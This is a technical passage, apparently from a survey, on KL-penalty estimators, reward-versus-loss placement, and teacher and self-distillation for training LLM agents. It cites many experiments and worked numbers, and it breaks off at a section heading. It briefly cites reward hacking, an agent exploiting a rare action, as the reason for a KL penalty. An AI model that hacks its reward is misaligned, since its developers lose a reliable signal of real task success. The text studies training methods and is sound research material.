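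People often prefer $k_3$ because it is less noisy, but this advantage depends on how far apart the policies are. In this example, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both have a standard deviation of about 0.67. If the trained policy were at 55% and 45%, the true divergence would be 0.005, and the standard deviations would be 0.10 for $k_1$ and 0.0007 for $k_3$. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes reducing the noise of the simple estimator with a statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellisation.

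The average of the per-token KL estimates is correct only if the tokens come from the policy being scored, according to PyTorch's documentation of its *k3 kl token estimate* function. Agent rollouts are slow, so trainers often update the model while rollouts from an older version are still arriving, which makes the estimate slightly inaccurate.

### In the reward or in the loss

The expected penalty changes with the parameters in two ways: the agent samples different tokens, and each sampled token has a different penalty. Its gradient therefore has two parts:

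$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big]$$

Subtracting the penalty from the reward treats $k$ as a fixed number, so it gives only the first part of the gradient. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss. It differentiates $k$ but treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so it gives only the second part.

The two parts can differ greatly. The table gives each estimator's values for the two-action example, followed by the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of the 90% action. The correct gradient is +0.20. A positive gradient means the penalty pushes this action's probability back towards 50%.

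| Estimator | Value if the agent takes the 90% action | Value if it takes the 10% action | Average value | Gradient in the reward | Gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.59 | -1.61 | 0.37 | +0.20 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | -0.10 | +0.20 |
| $k_3$ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | -0.20 | +0.40 |

$k_1$ works in the reward but has no effect on average in the loss. Using $k_3$ in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference, the opposite of the intended effect. Although $k_2$ gets the value of the divergence wrong, it gives the right gradient in the loss, at least for a single token. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) pointed out more generally that differentiating an estimate of the divergence usually doesn't give the gradient of the divergence.

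GRPO usually puts $k_3$ in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is that of the divergence in the opposite order, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, taken token by token. This mainly penalises the agent for abandoning what the reference does, and much less for doing something new. Suppose the choice is a single token and the agent now picks the one-in-a-million exploit half the time. The gradient pushing it back towards the reference is then about seven times weaker with $k_3$ in the loss than with the intended penalty. A trainer who adds the term to protect against reward hacking therefore gets less protection than they would expect from the formula.

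Shah and colleagues tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. Training with $k_3$ in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. Training with $k_1$ in the loss was unstable at several settings, probably because a term that averages zero still adds noise. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, and $k_1$ in the reward did better. At $\beta=0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% outside the training domain. Both stable combinations scored higher with a lower $\beta$.

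*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a different result for $k_3$. In its diffusion models, which generate text by a different process, $k_3$ in the loss caused gradient spikes, $k_1$ let the policy drift freely, and only $k_2$ was stable. Spikes are possible because $u$ has no upper limit. If the agent samples a token to which it now gives a probability of 0.1% and the reference gives 50%, $u$ is 500.

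### The drift that follows a token

On a sequence, the choice between reward and loss also decides which tokens pay for the drift. Write $\kappa_j$ for the log ratio of token $j$, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The divergence is the expected sum of these ratios over the trajectory, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\Big(\sum_j\kappa_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid h_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j\nabla_\theta\kappa_j\Big]$$

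The second term is zero on average, as the table showed for $k_1$ in the loss. In the first, the terms with $j<i$ also average zero, because the agent had already written those tokens when it chose token $i$. That leaves the drift from token $i$ onwards. Combined with GRPO's advantage, the weight on each token is

$$\hat A_{i}=\hat A^{\text{GRPO}}-\beta\sum_{j\ge i}\kappa_j$$

Yao, Wang and colleagues call this sum the future KL and their method FRPO. An early token affects everything the agent reads and writes afterwards, so the exact gradient also penalises that token for later drift from the reference model. The regulariser therefore has its own credit assignment problem, which a penalty in the loss ignores because it penalises each token only for that token's own drift.

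Suppose, for simplicity, that each command in the mug task is one token:

| Command | Log ratio | Future KL | Charge from $k_3$ in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the microwave | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| Open it | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Take the mug | -0.2 | 0.3 | -0.22 |
| Go to the sink | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 |

The first command is nearly as likely under the reference model as under the agent, so its local penalty is small. But FRPO gives it the largest penalty because it leads to the other commands. With $\beta=0.1$ and a GRPO advantage of +1.73, the first command's weight falls to +1.61.

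*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) computes the penalised advantage with the log ratio of the whole response. This also penalises each token for drift from the reference model that occurred before it, which adds noise without changing the expected gradient.

The stage at which the trainer subtracts the penalty also matters. If it does so before GRPO standardises the rewards within a group, small differences can become large ones. For example, if eight failed attempts have total log ratios between 0.1 and 0.2 and $\beta=0.01$, their rewards differ by at most 0.001, but dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into full-sized advantages. The agent then learns to favour the failed attempts that look most like the reference model's behaviour. FRPO avoids this by standardising the outcome rewards first and subtracting the future KL afterwards.

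This may explain why putting the penalty in the reward worked best for Shah and colleagues but led to collapse in all three of Yao, Wang and colleagues' models. Shah and colleagues used RLOO and Dr. GRPO, neither of which divides by the standard deviation.

FRPO's tests concern mathematics, not agents. Yao, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 12,000 problems and measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right. These are averages over their six test sets:

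| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a penalty | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with the penalty in the loss | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| GRPO with the penalty in the reward | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| FRPO | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

FRPO is clearly ahead only for the largest model. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary penalty did better, mostly because of two sets of competition problems. The ordinary penalty raised that model's score by nine points but lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's by almost three. On AIME 2025, one of the competition sets, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 51% with the ordinary penalty and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 22%. This reversal suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. The reported spreads don't measure that variation, because they come from resampling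 answers, not from repeated training.

Long agent trajectories could make the future KL hard to use. If an agent writes 5,000 tokens with an average log ratio of 0.01 per token, the first token's future KL is about 50. At $\beta=0.05$, this gives a penalty of 2.5, which is larger than the +1.73 for a success. A penalty shared by all actions at that point wouldn't change the expected gradient, but it would add a lot of noise unless the trainer subtracted a good baseline.

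### Training agents with and without the penalty

A frozen reference takes memory and an extra pass over every trajectory, and some methods drop it for that reason alone. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a science and mathematics model, omitted the penalty because the policy and reference didn't both fit on two GPUs. *iGRPO* (2026), also a reasoning method, tried several small values of $\beta$ and chose zero to save computation. *SLIC* (2026), a multi-turn method for designing analog circuits, keeps the penalty. Whether a method includes the penalty is therefore weak evidence about whether it helps, and direct comparisons on agents are scarce.

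Auzina and colleagues trained agents to play 20 Questions with and without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their plot of success during training shows no noticeable difference between the two. But they trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), which may already have limited how far the agents drifted. The plot also covers only the training words, so it doesn't show whether agents trained without the penalty lost earlier abilities.

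Travel planning gives a similar but less direct result. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to plan trips using seven tools. After the longest training, the two models met every constraint in 56.4% and 56.9% of plans over five runs each, and their scores on other planning and tool-use tasks mostly held up or improved. When only fully correct plans earned a reward, however, all five runs of the smaller model collapsed. No run included a KL penalty, so the results don't show whether one would have prevented the collapse.

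In a visual search task, by contrast, a weaker penalty gave worse results. *Where to Look* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to move through simulated rooms until its view matched a target picture. After supervised training on expert routes with written reasoning, the model succeeded in 24.8% of episodes. GRPO then lowered the success rate to 15.0% with $\beta=0.05$ and to 9.4% with $\beta=0.01$. The share of stops made at the wrong place rose from 2.4% to 10.9% and 23.5%, respectively.

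The reward explains much of this. During training, the model saw one step of an expert's route at a time and was rewarded for choosing the expert's next action. The model trained with $\beta=0.01$ matched the expert 72% of the time but had never practised recovering from its own mistakes. A weaker penalty let the model move further towards a goal that differed from the real one. The stronger penalty reduced the damage, but skipping this training would have been better than using either penalty.

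The training was not multi-turn, although the resulting agent acts over many turns. When Li, Zhu and colleagues trained on complete episodes, with a reward for approaching the target and stopping there, GRPO raised success from 50.8% to 51.4%. That run started from a different supervised model and used $\beta=0.01$ and a learning rate ten times lower. They didn't vary the penalty when training on complete episodes, so the drop from 15.0% to 9.4% can't show how much multi-turn training needs the penalty.

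The penalty may matter most when the reward is a poor substitute for the task, which would help reconcile these results. In 20 Questions and travel planning, the reward included success at the task itself, and the agents did well without a penalty. In the visual search experiment, the reward covered only imitation, and loosening the penalty hurt performance. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on a few experiments that also differ in model, learning rate and starting policy. Removing the penalty also does not guarantee stability, since GRPO still crashed without it in the Turn-PPO experiments on WebShop.

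A trainer can test this by measuring success on complete held-out episodes for two or three values of $\beta$, including zero, and for the model before training. Training reward is the wrong measure for choosing $\beta$, because a weaker penalty makes the reward easier to raise even when it is flawed.

### Which steps the penalty charges

The penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities, so it contains no information about which step led to the outcome. Suppose the reference model opens the microwave 10% of the time and the trained agent 60%, because opening it leads to the mug. Both models make a useless detour to the drawer half the time. The log ratio is 1.79 for opening the microwave and 0 for the detour, so the penalty applies only to the useful step.

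FRPO divides the penalty among the tokens more accurately, but it still penalizes movement away from the reference model. It can keep a bad update from going too far, but it also slows good updates. Credit for opening the microwave has to come from the reward, or from a comparison with a model that has more information about the task than the reference does.

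## Distillation from a teacher as credit for every token

A stronger model, called the teacher, can provide that comparison. It computes the probability it would have given to each token that the agent (here called the student) wrote during an attempt. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. Researchers call this on-policy distillation. It gives every token its own credit, even in groups where all eight attempts fail.

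The older approach, imitation, trains the student to reproduce recorded attempts by the teacher. If the teacher always walks straight to the microwave, the recordings don't show what to do after opening an empty drawer, and a student that makes one mistake soon reaches a situation it wasn't trained on. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student makes the attempts and the teacher only scores them.

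In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had the teacher write a fixed share of the turns and the student write the rest. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments. As the teacher's share rose from 25% to 75%, the average partial-credit score rose from 34.4 to 35.9, but the share of tasks completed fell from 16.1% to 14.8%. They suggest that a student trained with constant help copies the teacher's intermediate behaviour without learning to recover on its own.

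### One step with numbers

The advantage of token $j$ is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's:

$$A_j=\log\pi_T(a_j\mid h_j)-\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid h_j)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $h_j$ is everything before the token. Suppose the student in the mug task has found nothing on the countertop and writes "go to drawer". The last column shows the credit GRPO assigns if this attempt is one of two successes in a group of eight.

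| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Distillation credit | GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | 0.90 | 0.88 | -0.02 | +1.73 |
| to | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | +1.73 |
| drawer | 0.60 | 0.10 | -1.79 | +1.73 |

Distillation puts almost all of the credit on the word that caused the detour. The student gives "microwave" a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 50%, so that word would have received a credit of +0.92 if the student had written it. "Fridge", at 20% and 40%, would have received +0.69. Weighted by the student's probabilities, the three credits average -0.75, which is minus the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. This average is never positive, but trainers can subtract it as a baseline.

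Some trainers compare the student and teacher on more than the token the student generated. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, compare them on the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position. Training can then make the student more likely to generate "microwave" even when it generated "drawer". Both kinds of comparison require the teacher's probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. They are simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens.

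### Reinforcement learning with the teacher as the reward

On-policy distillation is a special case of the KL-regularised objective from the previous section, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *An RL View of OPD*. For any fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that gives the student's tokens a positive probability,

$$-\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_T}=\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

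Summing over the tokens and averaging over the student's attempts gives

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_T}\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j r_j\Big]-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad r_j=\log\frac{\pi_T(a_j\mid h_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j\mid h_j)}$$

Distillation maximises the left side, and the right side is a reward minus a KL penalty with $\beta=1$. This agrees with the formula for the best policy, since $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r)$ equals $\pi_T$.

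Changing $\beta$ changes the best policy. Suppose the reference gives two actions 50% each and the teacher gives them 80% and 20%. With $\beta=2$, the best policy takes the first action 67% of the time, between the reference and the teacher. With $\beta=0.5$, it takes that action 94% of the time, so the student exaggerates the teacher's differences from the reference.

The equivalence holds for the whole objective, but the usual update is simpler. Going to the drawer also affects every later history, so the exact gradient would count later disagreement with the teacher against that word, as the future KL does. The per-token advantage leaves out this later disagreement, which makes it less noisy but gives an early choice no credit or blame for its later effects.

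The link to reinforcement learning also suggests ways to reuse old rollouts. Li, Yang and colleagues replaced the usual update with one based on a squared difference of log-probabilities, which allows training on rollouts from earlier versions of the student. On mathematics problems, performance levelled off after about 10 batches of rollouts with reuse, compared with more than 40 without it. A similar reduction would save a lot of time in training agents, whose rollouts are slow, but the researchers did not test any agents.

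### Agreement with the teacher is not contribution to success

This reward does not include the outcome of the task. If the fridge and the drawer are equally good places to look and the teacher usually starts with the fridge, distillation penalises the student for starting with the drawer.

*ECOD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on WebShop with 1.5-billion-parameter students and a teacher of the same size trained with GRPO for 150 updates. Of 301 actions from the students' successful attempts, the teacher gave 197 a lower probability than the student did. Some of this is expected, because the actions were sampled from the student and so tend to be ones it gave a high probability. Plain distillation would still make many of these actions less likely, even though they led to correct purchases.

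They also made 2,400 comparisons on matched tasks, counting each model's successes in eight attempts. In 62.6% of them, the teacher succeeded no more often than the student, so it often had no measurable advantage to pass on. This doesn't show that the teacher was usually worse, because the figure includes ties, such as those where both models always succeeded.

Distillation can lower a student's success rate even when the teacher solves every task. Men and colleagues built a crafting game in which an agent combines ingredients over several steps to make a target item. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch, so they controlled everything the student had seen. Two teachers solved every task, but teacher A used the recipes the student had learned and teacher B used different, equally valid ones. On tasks of six to eight steps in the domain used for distillation, the student's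 success rate rose from 13.0% to 42.2% with teacher A and fell to 6.1% with teacher B.

Training with teacher B raised average success across all three domains and all task lengths from 26.1% to 31.5%, compared with 41.4% with teacher A. Men and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say that training with teacher B "fails completely". The student seems to have learned teacher B's general habit of planning before acting but lost some of its own recipes.

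### What goes wrong over many turns

After a few odd moves, a student can end up in a situation the teacher would never have reached, such as standing in the wrong room with the wrong object after ten failed commands. The teacher's probabilities may not be good advice there. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that the teacher's perplexity, which measures how unlikely the student's words are under the teacher model, grows from turn to turn. It fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200.

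Guided-OPD keeps early attempts close to the teacher's usual behaviour. At each turn, the teacher writes the response with probability $\beta$ and the student writes it otherwise. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The probability falls from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training, and the student writes every turn after that. The student learns to avoid output that the teacher assigns low probability when it writes the turn itself, and to assign probability to the teacher's responses when the teacher writes it.

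*State-OPD* (2026) traces the problem to the student's earlier reasoning. In standard distillation, the teacher reads everything the student has written, including mistaken beliefs about where things are. In the paper's experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher took over ALFWorld tasks restored to points that a student had reached. The teacher saw either the student's full history or only its actions and the observations.

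When the teacher continued from late turns reached by a 4-billion-parameter student, it succeeded in 10.2% of continuations with the student's reasoning kept and 30.5% with it removed. At early turns, removing the reasoning made almost no difference. With a 0.6-billion-parameter student, removing the reasoning raised the teacher's success rate by 12 to 14 percentage points at every depth. Each comparison uses only 32 starting points, and the 95% interval for the 20-point gain with the larger student runs from 5 to 37 percentage points.

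The same paper shows that measured disagreement between student and teacher can be misleading. When the teacher's input included the full history, the divergence between the two fell at later turns, which looks like successful learning. When the input contained the same student responses without the earlier reasoning, the divergence rose at later turns. The student's reasoning had apparently pulled the teacher's predictions towards the student's, which weakened the correction where the student still needed it.

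This is consistent with the rising perplexity, because the log of the teacher's perplexity on the student's words is, on average, the student's entropy plus the divergence between the two models. If the entropy rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the divergence falls from 0.3 to 0.1, perplexity rises from 1.65 to 2.01. Rising perplexity alone therefore doesn't prove that the teacher's advice is getting worse, and the continuation test is more direct evidence.

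State-OPD removes the earlier reasoning from what the teacher reads, while the student keeps its full history. Where the student is most uncertain, it also samples several complete responses for the teacher to score. The table gives average success rates. The two papers average over different sets of tasks, so only figures from the same paper are comparable.

| Source of the results | Teacher (success) | Student | Plain distillation | Guided-OPD | State-OPD |
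|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | 30B (27.7%) | 0.6B | 11.3% | 15.0% | – |
| | | 1.7B | 16.1% | 19.9% | – |
| | | 4B | 21.1% | 25.4% | – |
| *State-OPD* | 32B (33.3%) | 1.7B | 18.9% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| | | 4B | 26.1% | 25.2% | 31.7% |

Guided-OPD's gain of about four points did not carry over to the 4-billion-parameter student in the State-OPD paper's rerun. Guided-OPD's own ablations also suggest the gain is fragile. With the 1.7-billion-parameter student, lowering the teacher's share along a cosine curve gave 19.9%, along a straight line 17.0%, and along an exponential curve 15.8%, which is slightly below plain distillation. Such a small change in schedule probably shouldn't make that much difference, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

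State-OPD's gain with the larger student comes mostly from ALFWorld, where average success rose from 32.4% to 44.6%. Removing the earlier reasoning was enough to reach 41.7% and needs no extra rollouts. On ScienceWorld, State-OPD did about as well as plain distillation. Each result comes from a single training run.

### When GRPO wins and when distillation wins

Men and colleagues compared GRPO and distillation under controlled conditions. Every student had learned four good ways of planning from its pretraining data, and some had also learned four or eight bad ones, which skip the planning and pick a poor action. Men and colleagues then trained each student on short tasks (one to five steps), medium tasks (six to eight steps) or long tasks (nine or more steps), all from one of the three domains. GRPO used only success or failure as its reward, while distillation used a teacher that solves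 every task.

The table gives success rates in per cent over all domains and lengths. The last two columns give the share of tasks that the student solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Bad ways of planning | Training tasks | Before | GRPO | Distillation | GRPO, once in eight | Distillation, once in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short | 79.3 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 83.0 | 80.7 |
| None | Medium | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 81.0 |
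| None | Long | 79.3 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 83.2 | 81.0 |
| Four | Short | 26.1 | 36.2 | 42.7 | 53.5 | 47.6 |
| Four | Medium | 26.1 | 39.6 | 41.4 | 55.3 | 46.7 |
| Four | Long | 26.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| Eight | Short | 15.2 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 35.5 | 38.1 |
| Eight | Medium | 15.2 | 14.9 | 34.1 | 21.9 | 38.9 |
| Eight | Long | 15.2 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 21.6 | 38.3 |

When the student had no bad ways of planning, neither method helped, and distillation did slightly worse. When it had four, both methods helped a good deal. Distillation led by two to seven points with one attempt, and GRPO led by six to nine points with eight attempts. Distillation concentrated the student on the teacher's way of planning, while GRPO preserved more variety. GRPO might therefore be the better choice for sampling several attempts and keeping the best.

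In the last two rows, distillation more than doubled the success rate, while GRPO did not improve it. Men and colleagues attribute this to poor credit assignment in long attempts. A simpler explanation is that these students almost never succeeded at the tasks they trained on, so GRPO had little reward to assign.

The next table shows how often students solved tasks from the training domain before this training. It also gives the change in overall success rate, in percentage points.

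| Bad ways of planning | Training tasks | Tasks solved at least once in eight attempts | Change with GRPO | Change with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Medium | 45.6% | +13.5 | +15.2 |
| Four | Long | 9.4% | +12.3 | +15.1 |
| Eight | Short | 70.6% | +7.4 | +18.4 |
| Eight | Medium | 0% | -0.3 | +18.9 |
| Eight | Long | 0% | -1.6 | +18.6 |

GRPO failed on long tasks when the student could solve none of them in eight attempts, but not when it could solve 9.4% of them at least once. Updates in the failing runs also started out flat, as one would expect if every group had equal rewards. GiGPO would not have helped, because it also needs some successes. The teacher provided information about tasks the student could not solve, rather than better credit assignment.

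Training in stages might reach the same tasks without a teacher. After GRPO on short tasks, the student with eight bad ways of planning solved 28.1% of the medium tasks in the training domain at least once in eight attempts. About a third of that share was enough for GRPO to improve the other student on long tasks. Moving to medium tasks at that point might well have worked, but Men and colleagues did not try it.

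### The comparison with larger models

Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, compared the two methods on Qwen3 students with 150 updates each. They report average success rates over ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. Their own method, ATOD, combines distillation with GRPO.

| Student | Before | GRPO | Distillation | ATOD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 6.7% | 33.2% | 67.7% | 70.6% | 68.9% |
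| 1.7B | 15.6% | 40.3% | 64.9% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| 4B | 19.2% | 68.9% | 68.1% | 71.1% | 68.9% |

Distillation beat GRPO by 25 to 35 points for the two smaller students, but there was no difference for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. The smaller students' teacher was the 4-billion-parameter model after GRPO training, so GRPO had already done the credit assignment and distillation transferred the result. The largest student's teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model, also trained with GRPO, which was no better on average than the student trained with GRPO alone.

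GRPO sometimes worked even when the starting success rate was low. The 4-billion-parameter model solved only 0.8% of WebShop tasks before training and 82.0% afterwards. At that starting rate, about 6% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success if all tasks were equally hard. A few successes can therefore be enough, which fits Men and colleagues' results. However, on ALFWorld, GRPO raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same 0.8% to only 30.5%.

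### What a stronger teacher does to fairness

These results are a good reason to use distillation if a trainer already has a strong teacher and wants a small, cheap agent. They are much weaker evidence that distillation assigns credit better than GRPO does, because distillation had access to a model that could already do the task, while GRPO used whether each attempt succeeded.

The information gap between teachers and students was widest in the crafting game. The teachers' training data included the tasks that Men and colleagues later used for testing. The students practised on other tasks, so they weren't directly given the test answers, but this training let the teachers supply nearly perfect answers.

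Even a teacher the same size as its student has had training that a baseline without a teacher does not benefit from. Jin, Wang and colleagues added distillation to GRPO, using a teacher of the student's own size that GRPO had trained for 150 updates. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, this raised success from 57.6% to 71.3% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and from 54.5% to 68.3% on WebShop. For the 7-billion-parameter student, success stayed at 72.4% on the ALFWorld tasks and rose from 73.3% to 77.1% on WebShop. But the student with a teacher benefited from 300 updates, counting the teacher's 150, while plain GRPO had only 150, so GRPO trained for 300 updates would be a fairer baseline.

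To isolate the effect of per-token credit, a comparison should give GRPO the teacher's help too. The trainer could train the student on the teacher's successful attempts before applying GRPO, or have the student start partway through those attempts during GRPO. The comparison should also count the compute used to train the teacher and score the student's tokens.

### Combining the teacher with the outcome

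A student that only imitates has little reason to improve on its teacher, while GRPO learns slowly when successes are rare. ATOD adds the two advantages for each token:

$$A_j=\kappa\,w_k\,A_j^{\text{teacher}}+\rho\,A^{\text{GRPO}}$$

During training, $\kappa$ falls and $\rho$ rises, so the teacher dominates early and the outcome later. The factor $w_k$ is the weight of the turn containing the token. It addresses a position bias in plain distillation, where the gap between the models is larger at early turns than at late ones, even while the student remains uncertain at the late ones. Tan and colleagues scale the turn's disagreement $d$ and the student's uncertainty $u$ from 0 to 1 within each attempt, and set

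$$w_k=1-(1-d)(1-u)$$

A late turn with a disagreement of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.82, whereas disagreement alone would give it 0.1. Averaged over ALFWorld, WebShop and the three student sizes, ATOD scored 83.9%, compared with 80.7% when all turns had equal weight. Holding $\kappa$ and $\rho$ constant lowered the average to 74.1%, but almost two-thirds of that drop came from the smallest student on WebShop.

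The weights are less informative about where attempts go wrong. On average, the turn with the highest weight came 7% of the way through failed attempts and 21% of the way through successful ones. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that early decisions often determine failure. But the difference may come only from measuring position as a fraction of length, because failed attempts are longer. If failed attempts use all 50 turns, the reported average length implies that successful ones take about 16, and both percentages then correspond to roughly the third or fourth turn.

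ECOD instead decides when to listen to the teacher at all. Its weight is the product of three factors:

- how much more often the teacher succeeds than the student on the same task;
- 1 if the student's attempt failed and 0 if it succeeded;
- the share of the teacher's successful attempts that lasted as long as the current turn.

If the teacher solves a task in seven of eight attempts and the student in one, the factor for competence is about 0.6. If the teacher solves it in five and the student in four, the factor is about 0.04, because the difference could easily be chance. The rule for failed attempts stops the teacher from penalising actions in successful attempts, but the teacher still penalises good actions in failed attempts whenever it would have acted differently.

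Compared with plain distillation alongside GRPO, ECOD raised the 1.5-billion-parameter student from 71.3% to 74.2% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and made almost no difference on WebShop (68.3% to 68.5%). With the 7-billion-parameter student, it made no difference on ALFWorld and lowered WebShop from 77.1% to 75.4%. Jin, Wang and colleagues saw larger gains when they added ECOD to other distillation methods, with an average relative improvement of about 7% on WebShop. They trained each configuration once, and the reported spreads come from repeated sampling from the same trained model.

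### The same model as its own teacher

A trainer without a stronger model can make a better-informed one. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also reads privileged information $c$, such as the correct answer, a successful attempt or the location of the mug. The credit for an action is

$$A=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h,c)-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) propose two methods for training agents in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. In both, the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher sees the privileged information. π-Distill trains the model in both roles at once. OPSD (on-policy self-distillation) samples attempts only from the student and trains it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the teacher. The privileged information can be the actions of a commercial model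 that hides its reasoning, so neither method needs that model's token probabilities.

Bayes' rule shows what this credit measures. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another,

$$A=\log P(c\mid h,a)-\log P(c\mid h)$$

An action earns credit to the extent that it makes the privileged information easier to guess. For example, walking straight to the microwave earns credit because it suggests that the agent knows where the mug is. This is close to the information gain that IGPO rewards, except that the evidence here is the agent's own action rather than a search result.

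The credit can therefore discourage an agent from looking for information. Suppose the mug is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards, and a note on the wall says which. The student opens each cupboard 20% of the time and reads the note 20% of the time. The informed copy opens the right cupboard 90% of the time and each wrong one 3% of the time. It reads the note only 1% of the time because it doesn't need it.

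| Student's action | Credit if the mug is there | Credit if it is elsewhere | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a cupboard | +1.50 | -1.90 | -1.05 |
| Read the note | – | – | -3.00 |

Reading the note is the best action for an agent that doesn't know where the mug is, but it gets the lowest credit. More rollouts would not correct this, because the average credit is itself wrong. A critic that is given the reference solution can reward a lucky guess for the same reason.

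The signal can also vanish partway through an attempt. Once the agent has opened the right cupboard and seen the mug, the mug's location is no longer privileged. Both copies then have the same information, so washing the mug and putting it on the shelf get almost no credit. This creates another position bias, in favor of steps before the discovery. Using a full successful attempt as the privileged information would give later steps some credit, but it would also reward the student for following that particular route.

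Some methods use the informed copy as a teacher only in certain cases. Jin, Wang and colleagues describe HDPO, which uses self-distillation only in groups where every attempt failed, and only after checking that the informed copy's solution is correct. According to *State-OPD*, SMRC-SD gives privileged guidance only at states that a successful reference attempt supports.

Tan and colleagues also reran SDAR, which combines self-distillation with reinforcement learning and needs no separate teacher. SDAR averaged 25.4% with the 0.6-billion-parameter student, compared with 33.2% for GRPO. The averages were 41.9% and 40.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter student, and 64.4% and 68.9% with the largest. SDAR thus beat GRPO at only one size, and it scored lower than distillation from a larger teacher at all three. These are a competitor's reruns of one method, but they suggest that an informed copy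 of a small model is a poor substitute for a more capable teacher.

### Checking whether the extra information does the work

A gain from self-distillation may not come from the privileged information. The teacher's longer prompt can change how it writes, for instance by making its answers shorter or more confident, and the student may learn only that style. If the teacher is an older copy of the student, distillation also acts as a KL penalty, which can stabilise training without adding any information.

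A trainer can separate these effects by repeating the run with different information in the same prompt:

| What the teacher reads | What the run measures |
|---|---|
| The correct information for the task | The full effect |
| Information from another task | The effect of the prompt, plus any harm from wrong facts |
| The same prompt with the information left blank | The effect of the prompt's wording |
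| The student's own prompt | The pull towards an older copy, or exactly zero if the weights are the same |

If the run with a blank prompt achieves most of the gain, the information contributed little. A run with information from another task is harder to interpret, because the teacher may rely on facts that are wrong for the current task and train the student to act on them.

Checking the teacher before any training takes less compute. The trainer restores states that the student has reached and lets the model continue from them with and without the privileged information, as in the continuation test from *State-OPD*. If the model doesn't succeed more often with the information, the teacher has no advantage to pass on. Even if it does, it may succeed by skipping searches that the student needs, so the trainer should also check whether the teacher's actions make sense for an agent without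 the information.

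## Testing whether training improved the individual actions

Most of the results so far are success rates for complete attempts. A higher success rate doesn't show that an agent's individual actions improved, because an agent can also succeed more often by persisting longer or recovering from more mistakes. A trainer can test for improved actions by putting the models from before and after training in the same state and comparing what each does next. Zhu, Jin and colleagues did this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) and found that the trained model's actions were on average no better, except after errors and late in an attempt.

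### Two models in the same state

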